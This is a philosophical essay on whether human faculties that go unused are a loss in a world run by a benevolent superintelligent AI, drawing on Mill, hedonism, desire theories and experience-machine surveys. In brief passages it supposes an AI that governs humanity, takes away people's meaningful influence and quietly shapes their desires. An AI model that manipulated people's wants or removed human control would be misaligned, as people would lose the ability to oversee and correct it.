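# Whether unexercised human faculties are a loss once a superintelligence makes them unnecessary

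## The question, the terms and four lives to compare

Whether people lose anything when they no longer need to use their own faculties is a question in ethics and political philosophy. A faculty is a power that a person can develop and use, such as imagination, physical skill or practical reason, which is the power to form aims, deliberate about them and act on the result. The question is clearest in a world with a superintelligent ruler. This ruler is an AI system far more able than any human, and it is assumed to run human affairs for people's good. It grows the food, treats the sick, settles disputes and keeps everyone safe. People may still reason, work and make plans, but nothing practical depends on whether they do. The philosopher Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls this condition "post-instrumental".

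Assuming that the ruler is good and competent sets aside the two most familiar worries about such a system, that it would turn against people or make a terrible mistake. Either worry would be a reason to object to the ruler, whatever one thought about human faculties. Without them, the objector has to explain what is wrong with a world in which everyone is safe, healthy and content.

No such ruler exists, and superintelligence remains hypothetical, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* noted in November 2026. That same month, though, *People must remain in control of the future*, from the AI developer OpenAI, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Teslo (2026) reported in *Handing over humanity*, after three weeks in San Francisco, that many people there consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes.

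### Mill's automatons and his good despot

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill raised the question in two books. The third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) defends people's freedom to act on their own opinions at their own risk, partly because making choices exercises their faculties. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation, whereas someone who chooses it himself has to observe, foresee, gather materials for a decision, discriminate between the options, and hold to what he has decided. Mill thinks that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He grants that outside guidance might keep a person on a good path and out of harm's way without any of this effort, but he asks "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?"

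Mill then supposes that automatons in human form could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, decide lawsuits, and even put up churches and say prayers. He writes that it would still be "a considerable loss" to exchange human beings for them, even the men and women of his own day, whom he regards as "starved specimens" of what nature can produce. He thinks human nature is less like a machine built after a model than like a tree, which has to grow on all sides.

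For readers who share Mill's reaction, this passage supports the view that the value of human life lies in more than its output, since the world of automatons is worse even though it has the same houses and verdicts. It doesn't show that people lose something when a machine takes over their tasks. Mill imagines replacing people with automatons, whereas a superintelligent ruler would leave the people where they are and do their work. A reader could accept the whole passage and still welcome the automatons, because people who no longer had to grow corn would have more time to grow on all sides.

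Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) comes much closer to the present case. Its third chapter attacks the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill grants, for the sake of argument, good laws, good judges, light taxes and intelligent administration. He points out that this is a lot to grant, because the monarch would have to be "all-seeing", with detailed knowledge of every branch of administration in every district, and would have only the same twenty-four hours a day as the humblest labourer. A superintelligent ruler, unlike a king, would be suited to this job. Mill then supposes that the difficulty has been overcome and asks, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?"

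He answers that such people would be stunted, mostly because they would lack a motive to develop. Few people will bother to think when their thinking has no outward effect, or train for functions that nobody will let them perform. Some ability survives in the daily business of each household, among scholars who study for pleasure, and in the bureaucracy. The general public has at best a dilettante's knowledge of public affairs, like what someone who has never handled a tool knows about a mechanical art. Feelings shrink along with intelligence, because people don't come to care about a country when they have nothing to do for it.

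A superintelligent ruler would be worse than Mill's despot in one respect, since it would also take over the household business that Mill expected to keep some practical intelligence alive. It might be milder in another, because Mill's despot makes disobedience a crime, while a benevolent AI could leave every private pursuit open. Mill also warns that an enervated nation tends to fall to a stronger despot or a more energetic neighbour, and that people who are well governed in spite of themselves will not stay well governed for long. Neither danger arises if the ruler is able and permanent. Mill bases the warning on a sweeping contrast between Greece and Rome at their height and a stagnant "Oriental state", which is too crude to be strong evidence. His remaining claim, that the "principal element" of good government is the improvement of the people themselves, is a claim about value that a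 defender of the good despot can deny.

Mill also considers a despot who holds his power in reserve, permits a free press and lets people manage their local affairs. He thinks this would remove much of the harm of despotism, because people could again become capable of public business. But sooner or later the majority would disagree with the despot. He would then have to crush the opposition or give way and become a constitutional king. And however much liberty the citizens enjoyed, they would know they held it "on sufferance". So people may use their minds a great deal and still lack something Mill wants for them.

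### Six conditions under one word

That last case shows that "unexercised" is too loose a word, because it covers at least six conditions. The ability to find one's way across open country can illustrate all of them.

- Never developed: a child grows up with vehicles that go wherever she asks, and she never learns to read the land.
- Decayed: a guide who once knew the hills has lost the knack after years as a passenger.
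- Intact but unused: the guide could still find the way, and takes the vehicle.
- Used but not needed: a walker navigates with map and compass, though a vehicle would have brought her to the same place.
- Used but surpassed: the walker picks a good route, and a machine would have picked a better one.
- Used without control over outcomes: the walker has well-informed views on where the paths should run, and the authority that lays them out is free to ignore her.

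If anything is wrong with the guide and the child, testing them could reveal it. The walker would pass any test, because she navigates as well as ever and only the world in which she does it has changed. An argument that idleness ruins the mind therefore doesn't apply to her.

A people can also decay without any one person losing a power. Mill says that a free nation under a good despot relapses "in a few generations". The grandchildren need not have lost any powers themselves, because they never acquired the ones that the nation lost. If they are worse off, it must be by comparison with how they could have lived. The guide's complaint is different, because he can remember what he used to be able to do.

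Being surpassed and being unneeded often go together, but either can occur alone. A mediocre navigator on a hillside with no signal still needs her skill, even if machines she can't reach would navigate better. The best navigator alive has no practical use for her skill if nobody has to go anywhere.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the condition of having no control. The paper analyzes how AI could cause a civilizational catastrophe, and it includes among such catastrophes a world in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilization goes. To have that influence, people need a practical ability, through institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. This standard is fairly modest, since people need not supervise every action of the machines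 or understand every component. Mill's subjects, who are "only suffered to suggest" on practical affairs, do not meet it. A population would also fall short if a benevolent AI adopted its every suggestion but could stop whenever it chose.

### Good in itself, good for someone, and excellent

Philosophers say that a thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and extrinsic value if its goodness derives from something else. The extrinsic kind that matters most here is instrumental value, the value of a means to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good to satisfy their needs, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. At some point the answer has to be that the thing is just good, which means it has intrinsic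 value.

The everyday case for developing one's faculties is mostly instrumental. Navigation gets people home, medical training saves patients, and a habit of careful thought prevents serious mistakes. A superintelligent ruler could secure these results without human skill. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed to find out what has intrinsic value by asking which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation". Life under the ruler comes close to that test for human faculties, because it removes nearly all of their usefulness. They may still be a means to pleasure, since people often enjoy doing difficult things.

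What is good *for* someone can differ from what is good. Health is good for a villain, though one might deny that it is a good thing that the villain is healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, and theories of it usually fall into three families. Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories hold that it consists in getting what one wants, but they disagree about whether the wants that count are present ones, those about one's life as a whole, or those one would have with full information. Objective list theories hold that certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

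Perfectionism is the view that developing and exercising certain human capacities is good in itself, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys it. It fits awkwardly into the classification. As a theory of well-being, it explains why items belong on the objective list. Knowledge, for example, benefits people because acquiring it perfects human nature. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) favors defining perfectionism more broadly, in terms of an excellent life, which need not be the best life for the person who leads it. A doctor who ruins her health during an epidemic may live admirably even though her life goes badly for her.

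The difference between well-being and excellence affects whether unused faculties count as a loss. If using one's faculties is part of well-being, people who never use them are worse off, however content they feel. If it is only part of excellence, they may be less admirable without being worse off. Mill does not separate the two. His chapter title calls individuality one of the elements of well-being, but the question he asks shortly before the passage on automatons is about a person's worth. The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues in *Well-Being and Virtue* that the appeal of perfectionism about well-being depends heavily on people failing to distinguish well-being from related notions. If he is right, many people who feel sure that the ruler's contented subjects are badly off are really judging that those subjects are not admirable.

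Welfarism usually means the view that only well-being has ultimate value. A perfectionist about well-being can hold that view too, so the usual definition doesn't distinguish the two sides of this dispute. Here the term is used more narrowly, for the view that a capacity matters only for the welfare it produces, where welfare means good experience or satisfied desire.

### Four invented lives

Theories are easier to compare when we apply them to the same people. The four lives below and their numbers are invented. A, B and C live under the superintelligent ruler. D lives and works as people do now.

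| Life (invented) | Description | Satisfaction, out of 10 | Developed skill, out of 10 | Hours of demanding activity a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cared for, faculties never developed | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Able but idle | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| C | Active without being needed | 8 | 8 | 30 |
| D | Active, and others depend on the work | 6 | 8 | 25 |

Satisfaction is a rough stand-in for both enjoyment and the fulfilment of desire, though real people can have one without the other. A and B are equally satisfied, but B has seven more points of skill, so anyone who prefers B's life values an ability that B hardly uses. C is as skilled as B but spends twenty-eight more hours a week on demanding things and is one point less satisfied. Anyone who prefers C's life to B's therefore values using an ability, apart from having it, more than that point of satisfaction. D has the same skill as C and spends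 slightly fewer hours on demanding things, but is two points less satisfied.

Of the three comparisons, the one between C and D is the worst at isolating a single difference. Others need D's work and nobody needs C's, but C also has no control over how the world is run and lives beside a machine that does everything better. A preference for D could rest on any of these differences. B's assumed score of 8 may also be unrealistic, since someone who practises two hours a week may not stay at 8 for long.

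The first question in judging these lives is what counts as a loss. A drop in skill from 8 to 1 is bad only if some theory of value says why. The second question is factual: whether people under such a ruler would live like A or B rather than like C. Mill expected only "a few minds in a generation" to keep up the effort without a practical use for it, a prediction about motivation that evidence could prove wrong.

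This report considers last what a ruler may do about a loss, because even a real and likely loss does not settle that question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can hold a demanding view of what is good for people and still strictly oppose interfering with them for their own good. On some readings, Mill comes close to this position. State perfectionism, by contrast, holds that a government may promote valuable ways of living over worthless ones. Mill thought a despot who tried to do this by educating the people would run into difficulty, because whatever strengthens their faculties also strengthens their desire to use them without hindrance. People with a real education will therefore, in the long run, claim control of their own actions.

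## What welfare theories say about a contented, passive life

A hedonist ranks the four lives by satisfaction alone, with A and B tied at 9, C at 8 and D at 6. The seven-point difference in skill between A and B doesn't affect this ranking, nor do C's thirty hours a week of demanding activity. A desire theorist ranks the lives the same way, because the scores stand for fulfilled desires as well as enjoyment. On either view, a parent choosing a life for a child solely on the basis of the child's welfare should be indifferent between A and B and prefer both to C.

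D's work also benefits other people, and a welfarist who adds up everyone's welfare will count those benefits. But the ruler would feed and treat the same people anyway, so D's usefulness is no reason to reject the ruler.

### Push-pin and the case for accepting the ranking

Many readers will balk at a ranking that puts A level with B and above C. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, would have suspected prejudice. In *The Rationale of Reward*, he wrote that, "prejudice apart", the children's game of push-pin is equal in value to music and poetry, and more valuable than either if it gives more pleasure. He added that everybody can play push-pin, while only a few people relish poetry. Mill misquoted him in the better-known line that push-pin is as good as poetry when the quantity of pleasure is equal.

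Bentham distrusted the idea of good taste. Schofield, in the introduction to *Bentham and the Arts*, explains that for Bentham the phrase could mean only "I like it", because expected pleasure was the only measure of how good a taste was. Members of the ruling classes nevertheless used the phrase to claim superiority over everyone else.

The same reasoning applies to A. She enjoys her life, so anyone who calls it a poor life must appeal to a standard other than her enjoyment. Bentham would say that the critic is presenting a personal preference as a fact about value. Philosophers and writers have particular reason to take this charge seriously, because they make a living by exercising their faculties. But the charge doesn't prove hedonism, because the claim that only pleasure counts is also a judgement about value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, every theory of well-being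 ultimately rests on reflective judgement.

In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, the philosopher Roger Crisp (2006) asks for hedonism to be taken more seriously. He traces its decline to two objections, the charge that it is a "philosophy of swine" and Nozick's experience machine, discussed below. In his book *Reasons and the Good* (2006), Crisp also tries to explain why people resist hedonism. As Fletcher (2007) reconstructs the argument in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, hunter-gatherers who brought back more food would have received a larger share of it, along with esteem and status. People may value accomplishment today because doing so benefited their ancestors, and Crisp asks whether this is "a kind of collective bad faith".

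If Crisp is right, his explanation fits life under the ruler especially well, because accomplishment there no longer brings the benefits that gave it its point. People who pity A would be like someone who keeps hoarding food after a famine has ended. But Crisp concedes that this explanation alone does not debunk accomplishment, and Fletcher replies that a parallel explanation would debunk pleasure. Early humans who felt pleasure and pain strongly would have been more likely to do what helped them survive, so evolution also explains why people value pleasure. Unless Crisp can show why the argument counts against accomplishment but not pleasure, it gives no reason to prefer A's life to C's.

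A simpler argument for hedonism is that it seems odd for something to benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. If a ruler made A learn geometry and she hated every minute, many people would doubt that the lessons did her any good. This is a reason to think that enjoyment is necessary for a benefit, but it leaves open whether enjoyment is all that matters. Someone could still hold that C benefits both from exercising a skill and from enjoying it.

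### Boredom, self-respect and frustrated wishes

A welfarist can still say that idleness harms people if it worsens their experience or leaves their desires unmet. B may be bored, or think less of himself because nobody relies on him. He may have trained as a surgeon and badly want to operate. Any of these would lower his welfare on either theory. But B's score of 9 in the table already includes any boredom or frustration he feels. A reader who finds the 9 implausible is doubting the score and may still accept hedonism.

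The ranking depends on the numbers. If idleness lowered A's and B's scores by two points each, to 7, C would have the best life of the four at 8. Whether idle people become bored and unhappy is an empirical question.

The paradox of hedonism also gives hedonists a general reason to expect active people to do well. Someone who constantly aims at pleasure can't become absorbed in reading or playing games, and so misses the pleasure they give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people probably get more pleasure overall if they believe that such activities are valuable apart from the pleasure. A superintelligent ruler that cared only about pleasure might therefore encourage people to take their hobbies seriously, and might even prefer that they not become hedonists, but it would drop this policy as soon as it found an easier way to please them.

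### Faculties as a reserve

Skills also have value as insurance. If the ruler broke down, people who could grow food and set bones would fare better than people who could not. Suppose that a failure would cost each unskilled person 100 points of welfare and each skilled person 40. (These points are invented and are not on the ten-point scale used for the four lives.) Skill then saves 60 points if the ruler fails, and its expected value is 60 multiplied by the chance of failure:

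- At a 5% chance of failure, skills are worth 0.05 × 60 = 3 points.
- At a 1% chance, they are worth 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 points.

Suppose also that the tedious practice needed to keep the skills up lowers each person's score by 2 points. Keeping them up then brings an expected net gain of 1 point per person if the chance is 5%, and an expected net loss of 1.4 points if it is 1%. The break-even chance is 2 divided by 60, or about 3.3%.

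The argument weakens as the ruler becomes more reliable, and it disappears if the ruler can't fail. Higher stakes could offset greater reliability. If people came to trust the ruler so completely that they kept no stores, tools or institutions of their own, the unskilled might lose 400 points in a failure and the skilled 100. That 300-point difference would make skills worth 3 points even at a 1% chance of failure. Keeping up skills may also be less of a burden for some people. C enjoys practising, so it may be no burden to C, and then any chance of failure is enough to justify it.

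Even where the argument works, it supports less than a defender of human faculties would want. It gives people a reason to keep up farming and medicine, but little reason to keep up the cello. It favors B as much as C, because what counts is what each could do in an emergency. It also doesn't require everyone to be skilled. Suppose a tenth of the population kept up its skills, at an average upkeep of 0.2 points a head across the whole population. If those people could help the rest, so that the average loss from a failure fell from 100 points to 70, a 1% chance of failure would make their skills worth 0.3 points a head, which is more than the upkeep. This supports having a trained reserve, like a volunteer fire brigade, while everyone else is free to live like A. And someone who never learned to farm, under a ruler that never fails, has run a risk but has not lost anything.

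### Wants that shrink to fit

How satisfied people are depends on both what they want and what they get, so a ruler can raise satisfaction by changing either. If someone has six of the ten things she wants, the ruler could give her the other four. It could also persuade her to stop wanting them, and she would then have everything she wanted without any change in her circumstances.

Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people adjust to match the options they have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. Adapting is often sensible. A woman who will never dance professionally may be better off giving up that ambition and taking up gardening. It becomes troubling when someone else limits her options and then cites her contentment as proof that the limits do no harm. A superintelligent ruler could do this without forbidding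 anything, because it would teach the children, answer their questions, and know which small discouragements make a child give up the violin.

Some desire theorists try to exclude defective desires by counting only those a person would have if fully informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age. Offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he stays because he has no conception of either life, though it seems possible that he would be better off outside. A, who has never developed a faculty, resembles the monk. But on the encyclopedia's interpretation of the informed-desire theory, giving people something they would want if informed benefits them only if they actually want it, so A would first have to acquire the desire to be active. A ruler applying the theory might conclude that a different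 upbringing would have been better for her, but not that her present inactivity frustrates her desires.

A ruler can also add desires. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for more of it every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. If well-being is simply the sum of satisfied desires, starting the drug seems to improve a person's life, because a free and unlimited supply guarantees one strong satisfied desire a day. Some theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. This protects a person who had firm views about her life before the ruler began shaping her desires, but not A, whose views about her life as a whole also come from the ruler.

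A high satisfaction score is weak evidence that a ruler is serving people well when the ruler can shape what they want. This is less of a problem for hedonists, who can say that a pleasure is just as pleasant whatever caused it. But they must then accept that a person would be just as well off if the ruler adjusted her moods directly and gave her nothing to be pleased about.

### Nozick's experience machine

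In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes a machine that stimulates the brain to give any experience a person desires, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the body floats in a tank. In his 1989 version, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the user enters for life and forgets having done so. Friendly and trustworthy beings run the machines and offer them to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake. He argued that people want to do certain things and be a certain way, and that the machine offers only the experience of doing so.

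The experience machine is an objection to any theory on which only a person's mental states matter to her well-being. The objection usually doesn't apply to desire theories, because most people want to write the novel, not just to seem to write it. But if a person wants only the experience, desire theories also imply that she would be better off in the machine.

Most people's refusal to plug into the experience machine doesn't show that hedonism is false, since they could be wrong about what is good for them. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. People care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good for them. Experimenters have looked for other explanations.

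*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014) reports a survey of first-year students in two marketing classes and two philosophy classes. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (about 84%) preferred reality to the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine did not accept the scenario as Nozick set it out. Some worried, for instance, that the machine would malfunction.

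Felipe De Brigard's 2010 paper, *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the question by asking people whether they would leave a simulated life. In the scenario, as summarized by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to leave it. Only 3 of 24 participants chose reality when their life outside was in a maximum-security prison. Half still preferred to stay in the program when they would be a millionaire in Monaco outside it.

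De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are. People want to stay where they are, whether they believe they are in reality or imagine they are in a machine. De Brigard (2025) later suggests in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that risk aversion may also play a part.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figure of 13% choosing reality in the reversed case comes from the prison scenario. That scenario is a poor test of how much people value reality, since almost anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Monaco result is better evidence, though the sample was small, and leaving the machine would also mean leaving everyone the participant had ever known. Weijers notes another philosopher's finding that differences in how the scenarios treat relationships may exaggerate the apparent bias.

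Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether by asking students about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. About 55% of the students said the machine would be best for Boris himself. They had read that machine users feel as if they make autonomous decisions and strive for goals but don't really do either. In an earlier version the decisions really were autonomous, and about 60% of students (75 of 124) chose the machine. The gap is too small, and the groups too different, to show that real autonomy mattered to the students.

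Boris's machine life is also much more enjoyable than his real one. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone could think reality is good in itself and still recommend the machine to Boris, if they think the extra pleasure outweighs the loss. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives were equally long and equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose the real life.

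This result is less decisive than it looks, because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. But someone who thinks hedonism is probably true, but isn't certain, should still pick the real life, because doing so gives up no pleasure. Together, the surveys suggest that many people give reality some weight and pleasure much more, and that the original 84% exaggerates how much reality matters to them.

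### Why life A is not life in the machine

A enjoys real meals and swims in a real sea, and any friends she has are real people who like her. She doesn't falsely believe that she has written a novel. Anyone who refuses the machine because it deceives its users, or cuts them off from other people, can consistently accept A's life.

Nozick's point about wanting to do things applies to A, who does very little, but A, unlike someone in the machine, lives in the real world. Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, imagines a machine that many people share, where they make choices, form friendships and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that takes as much planning and skill as the real one. A climber there uses faculties that A leaves undeveloped. Most of Rowland's participants explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself. If it does, that counts in A's favour.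 If the thought experiment succeeds, it shows that something besides pleasure affects how well a life goes, but not that using one's faculties does.

A variant by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven is closer to A's situation. They replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. The share of participants choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%, so about half would accept unearned good feeling if they could keep their contact with the world. A's case still differs from the pill because A's pleasures are responses to things that really are pleasant.

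Crisp thinks the machine is a distraction and that a critic of hedonism should compare two people with the same net pleasure, only one of whom has the further good. Here, that means raising C's satisfaction to 9 and asking whether C's life is then better for C than A's is for A. A hedonist must say no. None of these surveys included that comparison, and one that did would face the same difficulty as Rowland's, because C would lose no satisfaction by being active. In the original table, activity lowers C's satisfaction by a point, so choosing C's life takes more conviction.

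De Brigard's reversal is also a useful check on readers who feel sure that A is missing something. They live more or less like D and may be attached to that life because it is theirs. They can imagine that they have always lived like A and are offered D's life, with its work, its dependants and satisfaction three points lower. Many might decline, but that would not show that A is missing nothing, because people raised as A was would want what the ruler had taught them to want.

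## Mill's test: asking people who know both kinds of life

Readers who live like D and people raised like A each know only one of the lives they are comparing. An obvious remedy is to ask people who know both, and in *Utilitarianism* (1861) Mill made their preference the test of which pleasures are better. He was answering critics who called hedonism a doctrine worthy only of swine. Earlier utilitarians had replied that mental pleasures last longer, cost less and carry less risk than bodily ones. Mill agreed, but he thought that some pleasures were also better in kind. If he is right, a point of C's enjoyment may be worth more than a point of B's, and a ranking by satisfaction scores can be wrong even for someone who cares only about pleasure.

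### How the test works

The judges must know both pleasures from experience and be equally able to appreciate and enjoy them. Mill also wants them to habitually observe themselves. Crisp (1997), in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, adds that they should have enjoyed each pleasure properly. Someone can't judge the pleasures of philosophy if they like reading Hegel only because it reminds them of a beautiful lecturer, or if they would read him only when locked in a room with nothing else to do.

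These judges compare either two pleasures or two whole ways of living, which Mill calls "modes of existence". They set aside the moral merits and consequences of each, so a preference based on a feeling of duty doesn't count.

Mill describes a weaker and a stronger preference. If all or almost all the judges decidedly prefer one pleasure to another, it is the more desirable of the two. If they would choose it even knowing that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other pleasure that they are capable of having, it is so far superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. Scholars disagree about whether the weaker preference is enough to show a difference in quality. Beaumont (2021) argues in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence* that it isn't.

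Crisp illustrates the stronger preference with a soul in heaven who must choose between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who was successful and cheerful and died at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which is mildly pleasant, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, and lasts as long as the soul likes. If pleasures differ only in quantity, a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's. Someone with Mill's stronger preference would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived. Beaumont points out, though, that Mill's wording covers only as much pleasure as a person could experience, so a million years as an oyster may fall outside it.

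When the judges disagree, Mill treats the majority's verdict as final. This seems to weaken the test from requiring almost all the judges to agree to requiring only 51 in 100. Mill replies that no one else can judge, since only people who have felt both of two pains can settle even which is sharper. Crisp takes him to mean that the majority is more likely to be right than the minority, though it can still be wrong.

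### Dignity and the tender plant

Mill calls it "an unquestionable fact" that people who know both kinds of life prefer the one that uses their higher faculties. He thinks no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if persuaded that the fool is more satisfied. He considers pride, love of liberty, love of power and love of excitement as explanations, but thinks the best name for this unwillingness is a sense of dignity. He believes everyone has this sense in some form. In people who have it strongly, it is so essential to happiness that they can't want anything that conflicts with it for more than a moment.

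Mill therefore distinguishes happiness from contentment. A creature with few capacities is easily satisfied, while one with many will always find its happiness imperfect. Mill still thinks it "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and says that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question. The satisfaction scores of the four lives are closer to contentment than to happiness, so Mill could accept that B scores 9 and C scores 8 and still think C happier. He says elsewhere in the chapter that a happy life should be decidedly more active than passive.

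One objection is that many people begin with high enthusiasms and later sink into indolence, so they seem to have known both kinds of pleasure and chosen the lower. Mill thinks they didn't choose, because they had already lost the ability to enjoy the higher kind. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that can die from lack of nourishment. In most young people, he says, it dies quickly unless their work and their company keep it in use. A superintelligent ruler would remove the work, and whether their company still kept the capacity in use would depend on how everyone else lived.

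### A hundred judges of B and C

Mill gives no survey to support what he calls an unquestionable fact, and nobody appears to have run one on his terms. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, an experimental study by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, comes closest. It assesses three rival views of what makes a life good for the person who lives it. But Mill requires his judges to have lived both kinds of life, and people can have a view about what makes a life good without having done that.

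Suppose 100 people take Mill's test. Each has spent ten years living like B and ten years living like C, and then says which life they prefer.

| Panel (invented) | Prefer C | Prefer B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 judges | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Without the 25 who chose C from duty | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| The same 75 after five idle years | 35 | 40 | 47% |
| Without the ten who changed their minds | 35 | 30 | 54% |

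The first change in the panel follows from Mill's rule about duty. In D's world an idle person lets others down, so people learn to feel that idleness is wrong, and they may still feel this under a ruler who has made idleness harmless. Mill has good reason to discount the feeling when asking what is good for the judges themselves. But a judge who chose C from duty might also have enjoyed C's life more. Instead of dismissing the 25, one could ask them to disregard duty and choose again. C's share of the full panel would then be between 45% and 70%.

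The judges then spend five idle years, and ten of them switch their votes to B. Mill would say that these ten can no longer enjoy what they gave up, so they are no longer competent judges. If we exclude them, C wins again, by 35 votes to 30. This should make us suspicious, because the exclusion removes only people who voted for B. If a change of mind in favour of idleness always proves that a judge has lost the capacity, no vote could ever count against C.

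Mill's reply can be saved by testing the capacity separately. A former cellist could play for an examiner and say whether she still enjoys it. If the ten pass, their votes stand and B wins. If they fail, their votes are excluded, but so are the votes of anyone among the original 30 who fails. Judges should also be tested on the other life, since after five busy years they may no longer be able to enjoy doing nothing.

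Even C's best result, 70%, is far from "all or almost all". It also doesn't establish the stronger preference. C's supporters accepted one point less satisfaction than they would have had as B, but they haven't said whether they would still choose C's life if its score fell to 3.

### Biased judges and mixed lives

The judges' training may also affect their verdict. Crisp quotes Alan Ryan's complaint that a philosopher who is only a "half-hearted sensualist" can't judge the attractions of debauchery, just as a sensualist flicking through Hume can't judge those of philosophy. Crisp replies that some people, including many philosophers he knows, do appreciate both, though he suspects that Mill's upbringing left him a somewhat half-hearted sensualist.

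A competent judge of the choice between B and C therefore has to be good at being idle. Someone from D's world who feels restless after three days on a beach is a poor judge of B's life because they haven't learned to appreciate it, like a schoolboy bored by Hume. Younger judges who grew up with both kinds of life might do better, but a ruler that brings them up can also influence their preferences. A shared upbringing also weakens Crisp's case for trusting the majority. Agreement among seventy people is good evidence for a view if they reached it separately, but if they all learned it from the same teacher, it is not much better evidence than the teacher's opinion alone.

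Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, doubts that people who know both kinds of pleasure have the preference Mill describes. A person who loves Mozart may still choose sex over the opera on a given evening, depending partly on how long he has gone without each. Hauskeller would refuse endless sexual pleasure if it meant never reading another book, but he would almost certainly also refuse unlimited books, and the time to read them, if it meant giving up bodily pleasure. He concludes that people need both, and that their reluctance to become happy oysters doesn't show that intellectual pleasures are superior.

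Defenders of Mill reply that the test works better on whole lives. Crisp thinks it would be reasonable to go without *Northanger Abbey* in return for a large and varied supply of lower pleasures, so long as one could read the rest of Jane Austen. But he still finds it plausible that a human life is better than a pig's, however long and intense the pig's pleasures are. Beaumont develops this into an interpretation of Mill on which quality belongs to a person's enjoyment of a whole mode of existence, made possible by having and exercising certain capacities. Within a single mode, the choice between a book and a dessert may depend only on the quantity of pleasure.

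This reply answers the opera objection to Mill, but it makes his test less useful for comparing B with C. They have the same developed skill, and B still uses his for two hours a week, so they may share a mode of existence and differ only in how much they make of it. If so, knowing that a human life is better than a pig's does little to help us decide which of them is better off. A and C differ much more sharply, since A lacks the capacities altogether. Beaumont also notes that someone who always chooses dessert over reading may lose the capacities that the higher mode depends on, so B could end up in something like A's condition.

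### Why nobody can judge A against C

The comparison between A and C has no competent judges. A has never exercised her faculties, so she can't say what exercising them is like. The ruler could teach her, but this would take years, and by the time she could judge, she would no longer be living A's life.

C isn't a competent judge either. C can eat the meals A eats and swim where she swims, but with a trained mind, and A's contentment depends partly on having no idea what else she might be doing. Crisp recognizes the general problem that each of us can live only one life and no human judge has lived as a pig. He replies that people eat, sleep and play much as pigs do, and so have a better idea of a pig's life than a pig has of theirs. He is probably right, and this supports trusting C over A if we must trust one of them, but it doesn't show that Socrates knows both sides, as Mill claims.

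An adult who learned to read at forty and remembers life before might be the nearest thing to a judge. Most people would expect her to be glad she learned. But she lived among readers, so being unable to read would have embarrassed her and made official letters difficult. A has no such troubles, because the ruler deals with the letters and none of her neighbours can read either.

### When the last people who knew necessity have died

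As long as some people under the ruler develop their faculties, a few of them can try several years of idleness and report how B compares with C. People who can judge D from experience would be harder to replace. Once everyone who had worked because others depended on them had died, no living person could compare that life with any other.

Later generations would still have the testimony of people who had known both kinds of life. Testimony can be good evidence, but these witnesses would have grown up in D's world and entered the ruler's world as adults. They might have been as bad at leisure as the man on the beach, and nobody could repeat the comparison with better judges.

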